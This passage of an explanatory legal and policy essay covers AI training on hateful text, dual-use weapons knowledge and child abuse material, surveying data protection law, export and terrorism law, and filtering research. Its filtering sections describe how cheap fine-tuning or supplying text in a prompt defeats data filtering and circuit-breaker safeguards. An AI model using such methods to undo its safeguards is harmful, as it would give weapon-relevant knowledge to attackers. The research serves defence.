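Publishing the model may count as publishing the posts, depending on how much of them the model memorised, even though the lab does not release them as readable text. German law defines "content" broadly enough to include what a data storage device contains, so a prosecutor could argue that the definition covers a weights file from which users can extract a particular post denying the Holocaust.

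Courts have disagreed in copyright cases about whether a model contains copies of the material it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that the models could reproduce. A week earlier the High Court in London had held, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy because they did not store the images used to train it. These were first-instance rulings on different models and different statutes. They do not decide whether a weights file contains hateful content under criminal law, where courts generally avoid reading an offence more broadly than its wording.

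Most of the model's output will be new text. If a user prompts it for racist propaganda and posts the result, the user is the obvious publisher. To hold the lab responsible, a German prosecutor would probably have to show that it intentionally assisted the user's offence. The lab could answer that it included the forum to make abusive output easier to suppress. That answer would be less persuasive if the lab released the model without correction, because Li and colleagues found that their uncorrected 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one.

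The British offence fits model weights even less well. "Written material" includes any sign or visible representation, and the judges in *Sheppard and Whittle* accepted that it covers text in electronic form. But a person who opens a weights file sees only numbers, which are not threatening or abusive. The EU's definition of terrorist content presents the same problem, because it covers material that incites, solicits, instructs or threatens.

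In the United States, no appeals court appears to have decided whether model weights are protected speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are also part of a computer program, but nobody writes them by hand or can read their meaning directly. The question makes little practical difference in the forum case, because the United States has no general hate speech offence that the release could violate. It would matter if a legislature tried to ban the release of models trained on such material.

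### Personal data in the posts

In Europe, data protection law may be the main legal obstacle to keeping a private archive of hateful or extremist material, because it restricts holding personal data as well as publishing it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, and an organisation needs a legal basis to store or use such information. Stricter rules apply to "special categories" of data, which include political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation.

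A hateful forum is full of sensitive personal information. Some users state their politics under traceable names, and others speculate about the religion or mental health of people they dislike. Removing usernames does little to protect people who are attacked by name in the posts.

*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, sets out how the GDPR applies to AI models. It draws attention to two points in a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, though it does not analyse special categories of data in detail. First, if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that stage, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole collection under the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception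 applies. Second, the exception for information that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves applies only if they intended, by a clear affirmative act, to make it accessible to the general public. This exception may cover a user who signs a political manifesto, but not the target of a rumour about an illness.

The lab also needs a legal basis for using the ordinary personal data, and the usual candidate is legitimate interest. The EDPB applies a test in three steps:

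1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative.
2. The processing must be necessary, so there must be no less intrusive way to achieve the same end.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the lab's interest.

A lab that wants to make its model less abusive can probably satisfy the first step, but the second is harder. Maini and colleagues found that rewritten pages improved safety more than the originals did, which makes it difficult to argue that a model needs the raw posts. Even if it needs the abusive wording, it hardly needs the victims' real names. At the third step, regulators consider what people could reasonably expect. Someone harassed by strangers on a forum would not expect an AI company to collect the abuse and train on it.

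EU or national law may also permit the processing of special categories of personal data for scientific research. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows this without consent if the research requires it and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. To publish the personal data, however, the researcher needs the person's consent, unless publication is indispensable for presenting findings about contemporary history. A lab could therefore keep some archives privately but would have to remove the personal data before releasing them.

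It is unclear whether commercial pretraining counts as scientific research. In a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed a definition that would have included research with a commercial aim. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, noted that a compromise draft in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop this definition. That draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would make the status of research depend on objective features of the work and not solely on what the organisation declares, so a company could not obtain the exception just by calling its training run safety research.

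On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed a negotiating position that would make explicit that organisations may rely on legitimate interest to develop AI. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would then automatically prevail over people's privacy, but Cornelißen, in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), expects the case-by-case balancing to remain.

Cornelißen describes a much narrower exception for special categories of data. A company could not deliberately collect this sensitive data, though its training data could include some incidentally. The company would have to delete any it found or, where deletion was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

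The lab might reply that it collected the forum for its abusive language and that the sensitive facts are incidental. This is a reasonable argument for training, but the February draft required developers to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. Choosing a forum devoted to politics and personal attacks suggests that the lab did not. The more carefully the lab inspects and labels the posts, the more sensitive data it will find and have to delete. Publishing the dataset would also pass any remaining sensitive data to third parties.

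None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations can begin. Until the institutions agree, the existing GDPR rules and the EDPB's opinion continue to apply.

Another part of the package amended the EU's AI Act and has been in force since July 2026. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, the agreed text allows developers to process personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A lab might use this to justify keeping some posts to test whether its model treats ethnic groups differently, but it would find it harder to justify keeping an entire forum for pretraining.

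Data protection law can also apply to the trained model. The EDPB considers that information about people may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even when nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. If the lab's model can repeat a rumour about a named person, publishing the weights may also publish personal data.

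The EDPB expects a company that later deploys the model to check whether the developer obtained the training data lawfully, with more scrutiny where the risks are greater. If the developer truly anonymised the model, earlier violations would not normally make the model's later operation unlawful under the GDPR, but they would still be violations by the developer. Regulators can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and in serious cases can order it to delete the dataset or even the model.

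### What is illegal and what is only embarrassing

Kilcher's model had severe consequences for him, although no prosecution appears to have followed. He released bots based on it onto 4chan, where they wrote thousands of posts. Hugging Face, which hosted the weights, first restricted access and then blocked downloads. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning what he had done.

An American lab that keeps or publishes a hateful archive faces risk mostly from private parties. The First Amendment restrains the government, but a private repository may delete the files, a cloud provider may enforce its terms of service, and customers or staff may leave. The lab may decide to drop the archive for these reasons, but that would be a business decision and not evidence that American law forbids such archives.

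In Europe, a lab may keep personal data from a forum for years without complaint because the people it concerns do not know the archive exists. If the lab has no legal basis for holding the data, it is breaking the law throughout that time, even if its reputation suffers little damage.

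## Dangerous technical knowledge: filtering experiments and legal controls

For dual-use knowledge, most experiments favour removing the material from the training data, especially if the developer will publish the weights. A model can understand insults without using them, but if it has learned a weapon-relevant method, anyone who gets past its refusals can obtain that method. However, filtering also removes some useful scientific knowledge, and people with the right data can undo the filtering with little effort. The law rarely stops a developer from training privately on such material, though a British possession offence could.

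Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards mostly leave the dangerous knowledge in the models' weights.

### How well filtering removes knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* suggests a reason why filtering works better for technical knowledge than for toxicity. Technical knowledge consists of specific facts that appear in a small share of documents, which a filter can target, whereas toxicity is a tendency that a model can pick up from many sources and express without knowing anything precise.

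To test this, they trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To filter the training data, they had another model list key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. A training document counted as suspect if it contained at least two of the terms, and 8 to 9 percent of documents did. The strict filter deleted every suspect document. A milder, two-stage filter sent suspect documents from the last 50 billion tokens to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. The two-stage filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

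The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. A model can score 46 percent on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not reduce their general ability.

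They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the threat-related documents. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the protection from circuit breaking but not the protection from filtering.

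Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in a prompt. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer before the question, filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two defences work better together. An attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text still defeated each defence and the combination.

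Filtering also adds little to the cost of an attack if the attacker already has suitable data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that one such fine-tuning run would then cost about $50 in computer time. Getting the data may be harder. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. A filter is therefore more likely to stop an amateur than a group with its own biologists. The documents a developer filters out would also be valuable to an attacker, because someone has already collected them. The *Deep Ignorance* team published its models but withheld the documents it had removed.

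### What filtering costs ordinary science

A filter that deletes whole documents also removes their harmless parts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because small models can learn enough medicine for its absence to be measurable, and checked whether the models retained their knowledge of biology. A classifier marked medical tokens in the training text. In one version, the model could read those tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

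With the placeholder method, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were deleted instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other subjects. Their medical answers were often fluent nonsense, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Such answers would be acceptable for a weapons question, but they are a poor result if the filter has removed medical knowledge that patients ask about.

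Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested filtering on weapons-related material itself. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents that a classifier rated as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing would score 25 percent, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance:

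(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores for prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly at the chosen setting. Stricter settings mainly lowered scores in chemistry and biology. But even the unfiltered model was less than 9 points above chance, so the experiment shows little about how filtering would affect a model able to give an expert serious help. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

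The protein study did test this, on specialised biological models, whose developers usually publish the weights. The researchers, several of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering weakened the larger models' predictions about viral proteins and barely affected their predictions about other proteins, although one virus family accounted for most of the effect. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80. Since many viral sequences are public, an attacker would not have to pay experts to compile them.

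It is hard to know how well filters work in commercial models. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in 2025, especially for hazardous biological knowledge, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that found one implementation of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. The paper adds that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed, which makes comparisons difficult.

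### Reasons to keep the material

Vaccine developers and hospital laboratories use much of the same biology as someone planning an attack. The overlap is at least as close in cybersecurity, where people use the same knowledge to find a flaw whether they intend to repair it or exploit it. Filtering either subject from the training data makes the model less useful to defenders, while well-resourced attackers may have other sources.

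Anthropic's later experience supports this objection. One of its safeguards researchers said that removing only material directly about chemical and biological weapons had little effect on what its models could do. Removing enough to matter would probably have meant losing a broad range of biology and chemistry. The company also expected filtering to matter less as models learned to do their own research online. It chose to rely on classifiers that screen conversations. A company can do this if it runs the model on its own servers, but classifiers don't help once the weights are published.

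The point about online research is serious because filtered models used supplied text well. *Deep Ignorance* responds that a person could run the same search without the model, so the model adds little. This seems less convincing for a very capable model, which could explain and combine sources that a novice would not understand.

Classifiers also need examples of the documents they are meant to detect. Chen and colleagues had no labelled weapons documents, so they generated some by putting weapons-related exam questions to a version of Claude that does not refuse. The classifier that did best on these artificial documents needed too much compute to run on the whole dataset, so they used it only to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. A model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real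 web documents differ too much from the artificial ones for the classifier to work well on them. If so, developers who are not allowed to hold real examples will build worse filters.

A detector is a separate model, though, so its training examples need not enter the pretraining data of the model that the public uses. The developer may not need the most sensitive examples at all. When Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear weapons questions with the US National Nuclear Security Administration in 2025, officials supplied a list of warning signs that they could share outside classified systems, and Anthropic used the list to generate artificial prompts.

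Some researchers also argue that a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it, but Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse without that knowledge, at least when its training data is filtered by token. After training to refuse medical questions, the model that had never trained on medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered model learned only to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It could not reliably tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily have it refuse one and discuss the other.

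A newer technique gives developers a safety reason to use the dangerous documents during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine as the stand-in. They filtered out medical documents and trained on the rest, but after every 50 steps they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make the model match an unfiltered one. At about a billion parameters, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. In their smallest model, the technique only tripled the amount needed. Performance in biology fell somewhat more than with document filtering, but less than with token filtering.

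These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers in general, which a model can get better at partly by learning their vocabulary and style, while *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of specific facts. Still, 2 million tokens is only a few hundred long papers. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on weapons-related material or in a large model. If it does, a rule requiring developers to delete dangerous documents immediately would prevent them from using a defence stronger than deletion.

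### Holding the knowledge separately

Much of the conflict between defenders' needs and public safety would disappear if a developer could keep dangerous knowledge separate from the public model. *Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. In the simplest arrangement, a company could use this weakness of filtering to serve approved biologists, by connecting the model to a database of dual-use documents that only they can access.

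A company could also train a second model. Rathi and Radford propose giving the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. The company could make the unfiltered model by training the filtered one further on the removed material, which would cost much less than training from scratch.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, produced both versions in a single training run. Their method, called GRAM, adds a small removable module to each layer of the model for every restricted subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared weights learn from it only some of the time. The developer can later delete the module or switch it on for approved users. The researchers tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in a model with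 800 million parameters. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering, and one training run replaced five. In a further test, which kept only the virology module, the results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

GRAM, like an earlier method that confined knowledge to removable weights, did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. With its modules removed, the GRAM model had as much knowledge of the restricted subjects as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. The filtered model had as much as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through, because it had learned from the unlabelled dangerous text.

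The method has not yet had a hard test. Roland and colleagues gave their simulated attacker only about half a million tokens, and they warn that there may be no method that can cleanly separate a dangerous subject from a useful one that overlaps with it. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any of its production models and may never do so. A developer who keeps the modules must also protect them, since anyone who stole the full set of weights would have all the knowledge missing from the public version.

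All three arrangements weaken the case for putting dangerous knowledge in a model that everyone can use. But in each, the developer still holds the dangerous documents, so the arrangement is lawful only if private possession of those documents is lawful.

### American law on disclosure

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* comes closest to a ban on a whole category of knowledge. The Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Even a private physicist's own calculations can qualify, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret".

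The criminal provisions are narrower than the definition. Acquiring Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Disclosing it is a crime if the person has that intent or has reason to believe that someone will use the data for either purpose. A lab that privately trains on a web crawl containing some Restricted Data would not normally meet either test. Separate rules limit who may see classified documents that a lab obtains through government work, and where the lab may store them.

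Publishing the model would be riskier. If the lab knew the model's weights could reveal weapon designs, a prosecutor could argue that the lab had reason to believe a foreign state would benefit. The government can also ask a court to block publication. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a judge temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although its author said he had worked from public sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. A model that pieced together a weapon design from public facts would raise the same question.

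Export controls restrict the sharing of technical information. The Commerce Department's *Export Administration Regulations* cover dual-use technology, and the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* cover military technology. Sending controlled information abroad or sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States can require a licence. The Commerce Department calls the second case a "deemed export".

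Both sets of rules exclude information that is already public. The Commerce rules exclude unclassified technology that anyone can obtain and pass on, for example from a journal or an open website. Most of a web crawl therefore falls outside these rules, even if some of it is dangerous. But certain computer files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm remain controlled even after someone posts them online.

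Export controls can apply if a lab trains on unpublished technical data, perhaps from a defence contractor. Training in the United States with only American staff is not an export, but giving a foreign engineer access to the dataset or copying it to a data centre abroad might be. If the model memorised the data, sending the weights abroad could also be an export, although the rules don't specify how much of the data a model would have to reveal for the transfer to count as one.

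The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes a third American law, section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code, which forbids teaching or distributing information on how to make or use explosives, bombs and similar devices, or weapons of mass destruction. The ban applies only if the person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. In a shorter version of the report, the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have treated electronic transmission as distribution in other contexts, and that Congress had the internet in mind.

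Private training involves no recipient, so section 842(p) does not apply. Publishing a dataset or a model for general use would not normally violate it either, because the developer neither wants an attack nor knows of a particular person planning one. The risk is greater for a company that runs a chatbot. If its staff read a conversation in which a user announced a planned attack, and they let the model keep giving instructions, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew of the user's intent. No court appears to have decided such a case.

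### Possession under British law

Section 58 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2000* can apply before a lab releases anything. The section makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 the offence has also covered viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years, and the prosecution does not have to prove a terrorist purpose.

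In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited the offence in two ways. The information must by its nature call for an explanation, which excludes everyday items such as published maps and timetables. The prosecution must also prove that the defendant knew what kind of information the record contained. Much dual-use research lies between a general virology textbook, which would probably fall outside section 58, and an attack manual, which would clearly fall within it.

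A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence. The Act lists academic research, journalism, and cases where the person did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the document contained such information, but other excuses can also qualify. Once a defendant has produced enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The effect on an AI developer depends on what it does with the documents. A lab that has never examined its web crawl may not know that it contains a manual, but one that runs a good filter knows about any manuals in the documents it has checked. If it promptly deletes them, it has an obvious excuse for having held them briefly. If it keeps a small, secure collection to train a detector, it still seems to have a good excuse, particularly if the lab is at a university. A company would have to persuade a jury that its safety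 research deserved the same treatment.

Pretraining a commercial chatbot on the manuals would be much harder to excuse. The developer would have to explain why it needed the text in the model, and filtering experiments suggest that the model is safer without it. A company using Glarou and Jaggi's method could give a better reason, because it would be training on the documents to make the knowledge harder to acquire. No British court appears to have considered either situation. The Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to a prosecution, which makes a case against a careful lab unlikely, but the lab still would not know in advance what it may keep.

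### Proposals for tiered access to pathogen data

None of these laws was designed for the biological data that models learn from. Export controls do not apply to much of this data because it is public, and a virus genome does not itself explain how to make a weapon. At a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent AI from being used for purposes such as developing biological weapons.

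*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Higher levels have stricter access controls. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article by Bloomfield and colleagues in *Science*, asks governments and research funders to adopt such restrictions for a narrow set of data and to review the restrictions regularly. They would apply mainly to new data that connect a virus's genes to its dangerous properties. Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, estimates that about 1 percent of biological data would be restricted. Medical researchers already use comparable systems for patient records, such as OpenSAFELY in Britain.

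Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that nobody should post it where downloads are anonymous. She also said in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers currently have no expert guidance on which data are dangerous, so some make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data. An agreed set of levels would help developers even if it never became law, because they could filter less biology if they knew which parts were dangerous.

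A complementary proposal is to control access to the finished models. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends sorting biological AI tools by risk and checking who wants to use the riskier ones and why. The two proposals depend on each other. Restricting a dataset achieves little if a developer with access trains a model on it and then publishes the weights, so permission to use the data would have to include conditions on releasing the model.

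The main worry is delay. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires both proposals, examines how the levels would have worked in early 2020. Scientists posted the new coronavirus's genome openly that January, and vaccine developers began work within days. A system that made each of them apply for access could have led to more deaths. Any workable version would need a way to release data quickly in an outbreak, even though the data might be dangerous for the same reason they were urgent.

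Restricting access could also make export law apply again. Data that only approved users can obtain are no longer public under the Commerce Department's rules, so sharing controlled technology from such a database with a foreign colleague might need a licence. The restrictions would also come too late for the many viral genomes already online, so developers would still have to decide for themselves whether to train on them.

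## Child sexual abuse material: what the law on possession forbids

Keeping even a private copy of child sexual abuse material is a crime, unlike keeping most hateful text or technical documents. In the United States, Britain and the EU, a developer who knowingly puts real abuse images into a training set will normally have committed a serious crime before training begins, and wanting a safer model does not by itself excuse it. The law is less settled on wholly synthetic images, and on things that are not images but can be used to find or produce them, such as a list of links or a model's weights.

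### The American offence

US federal law still uses the term "child pornography" and defines it as a visual depiction of a person under 18 engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The definition therefore excludes text. Section 2252A of title 18 of the US Code, *Certain activities relating to material constituting or containing child pornography*, forbids knowingly possessing such an image, or accessing one with intent to view it. The older section 2252 forbids much of the same conduct. Prosecutors must also show a link to interstate or foreign commerce, which is easy when the image came from the internet. The maximum sentence is normally 10 years, or 20 if the image shows a child under 12.

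A person who knowingly downloads an abuse image has received it as well as possessed it, and receiving carries a minimum sentence of five years. A developer that searched for such images to train on would risk the heavier charge of receiving them.

Both offences require knowledge. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court held that section 2252 requires a defendant to know that the material is sexually explicit and shows a minor. A lab that unknowingly collects an abuse image in a crawl of a billion pictures does not commit the offence.

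Whether a lab knows it has abuse images is harder to say when it expects a crawl to contain some but cannot identify one. Developers of image models have all had reason to expect this since 2023, when researchers found suspected abuse images through LAION-5B. American courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Merely failing to scan a dataset probably does not meet that test, but cancelling a planned scan because of what it might find could. No court appears to have applied the rule to training data.

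*Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) describes knowing possession of photographic abuse images as close to a strict liability offence, because prosecutors who have proved knowledge do not also have to show that the material is offensive or worthless.

Section 2252A provides one narrow defence, for people who come across fewer than three images. They must have acted promptly and in good faith, either destroying the images or reporting them to a law enforcement agency and giving it access, without letting anyone else see them. Section 2252, in the U.S. Code (2020), has a similar defence for "less than three matters". This version looks more generous because a "matter" can be a whole disk, but prosecutors can avoid it by charging under section 2252A.

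The defence is of little use to a developer. A contaminated dataset may contain hundreds of images, and anyone who keeps even one for training has not promptly destroyed it. The defence also applies only to possession, so it would not cover a charge of receiving.

### Good motives

The federal offences require knowledge but not a bad purpose, and people who gave respectable reasons have lost in court. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), a radio reporter said he had exchanged abuse images while researching a news story. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment gave him no defence, even if his account was true.

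*Doe v. Boland* (2012) is closer to a safety researcher's situation. A lawyer working as an expert witness edited innocent photographs of two real girls into sexual scenes to show courts how hard it was to tell real images from fake ones. The appeals court upheld a $300,000 award to the girls and said he could have shown this without using pictures of real children. A developer who trains on abuse images to improve a model's refusals would face a similar question about alternatives. Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, in which unsafe training images made an image generator worse, would not help the developer's case.

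The courts are this strict because they are trying to prevent further harm to the child. An abuse image is a lasting record of a crime against the child, and further copies and viewings add to the injury whatever the holder intends. Under a purpose test, any collector could also claim to be a researcher. A developer could ask Congress for an exception on the grounds that nobody looks at a training copy and that a copy obtained from the police creates no demand for new abuse, but the existing offence does not depend on either point.

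In 2021 Germany raised the minimum sentence for possession to one year, leaving little room to consider motive. Prosecutors then had to bring serious charges against parents and teachers who had kept or forwarded an image to warn others. In 2024 parliament lowered the minimum for possession to three months. Such conduct is still illegal, but prosecutors and judges can treat it more leniently.

### Reporting and preserving

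American law imposes further duties on a "provider", a company that offers the public electronic communication, or computer storage or processing over a network. Under section 2258A of title 18, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider must report an apparent offence involving abuse images to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline. A chatbot company that stores users' pictures probably counts as a provider, but a lab that only downloads datasets may not.

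A provider must report abuse images once it knows about them, but it does not have to search for them. According to *Title 18, §2258A*, a summary of the law, a provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. For smaller providers, the limits are $600,000 and $850,000.

A provider that reports an image must also preserve it. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the U.S. preservation period from 90 days to one year. The provider must store the files securely during that time and may keep them longer for child protection. So a provider that finds an abuse image in its training data should remove it from the dataset but must keep a copy as evidence for investigators. This duty does not permit the provider to train on the image.

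Congress wrote these rules with users' accounts and messages in mind, and how they apply to a company's own research data is not entirely clear. Amazon nevertheless reported large numbers of suspected files it had found in data collected for AI training. If a lab that is not a provider finds 200 suspected images, it has too many for the defence in section 2252A, and reporting them gives it no automatic immunity. Prosecutors would be unlikely to charge a lab that reported promptly, but they legally could.

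Synthetic images add to the difficulty because a reviewer often cannot tell whether a realistic image shows a real child or what data the model that made it was trained on. The reporting duty covers apparent violations of section 2252A, and Pfefferkorn expected companies to report everything, since failing to report a real image is risky and reporting a fake one has almost no downside for them. NCMEC had already received more than 31 million reports from platforms in 2022, and each false lead takes time from the search for real victims.

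### Real and synthetic images

Under the First Amendment, what American law can forbid depends mainly on whether making or sharing the image harms a real child. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling sexual images of real children. It reasoned that the images record the abuse, that their circulation adds to the harm, and that sales give people a reason to produce more. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to punish possession at home, because reducing demand might reduce abuse.

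In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the court refused to extend this reasoning to images made without a real child. Congress had banned pictures that merely appeared to show a minor. The government argued that such pictures could encourage abusers, help them groom children and make it harder to prosecute cases involving real images. The court replied that the images recorded no crime, that producing them created no victims, and that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

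Congress responded in 2003 by rewriting the definition in section 2252A to cover computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, though a defendant can escape most charges by proving that no actual minor was used. It also passed section 1466A, which covers drawings and computer images of minors if they are obscene. A work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. For years prosecutors seldom used section 1466A. Pfefferkorn counted 7,475 court decisions citing section 2252A by December 2023 and only 138 citing section 1466A.

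Her analysis also shows that a synthetic image may fall outside constitutional protection if the model that made it learned from photographs of real abuse. The argument is that such an image "involves the use" of a real minor, and that a market for training data could encourage new abuse. No appeals court appears to have ruled on this argument. The table gives the legal position for each kind of image.

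| Kind of image | Can US law punish making or sharing it? | Can US law punish possessing it at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child's abuse | Yes | Yes |
| Real child's likeness edited into a sexual image | Yes, in most appeals courts that have ruled | Probably |
| Synthetic image from a model trained on real abuse images | Probably, though untested | Probably, though untested |
| Wholly synthetic and obscene | Yes | Not in Wisconsin, Illinois or Indiana, after a 2026 ruling |
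| Wholly synthetic and not obscene | No | No |

If Pfefferkorn is right, adding abuse images to a model's training data for safety could perversely make sexual images of children that the model later produced illegal, even where the same picture would be protected if it came from a model trained without abuse images.

### The August 2026 ruling

The 2026 ruling concerned Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. In 2023 Meta, Instagram's parent company, reported that an account had sent AI-generated abuse images to a minor, and investigators traced the account to Anderegg. Prosecutors say he used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on his laptop with added components that let it depict genitals. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges in 2024, it said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". He faced four counts under section 1466A, for producing, distributing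 and possessing obscene images and for sending them to a minor.

On 25 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession count in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. Judge Lee (2026) relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, the 1969 case that protected a man who kept obscene films at home. The government had conceded that the images did not show any actual child and could not be linked to one, so *Ferber* and *Osborne* did not directly apply. Its remaining arguments concerned grooming, the normalisation of abuse, the market for real images and the difficulty of proving that a child is real. The Supreme Court had rejected all of them in 2002, and lower courts must follow its decision.

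The judges were uneasy about the result, and in a separate opinion joined by Judge Kolar, Lee asked the Supreme Court for guidance. He noted that researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major training dataset, and that demand for synthetic images might therefore increase demand for real ones to train on. That would bring back the concern behind *Osborne*. The government had not raised this argument, and the record contained too little evidence to decide it. The argument seems most persuasive where someone has retrained a model on abuse images. Prosecutors would find it harder to show that a person using an ordinary public model had created demand for real images.

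The ruling gives a developer very little protection, because it covers possession in a home and a company's data centre is not one. The counts for producing and sharing the images remain. Section 1466A's ban on sharing can cover even crude drawings. In March 2026, Hall and Carpenter's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked the Supreme Court to review a man's conviction over a hand-drawn cartoon.

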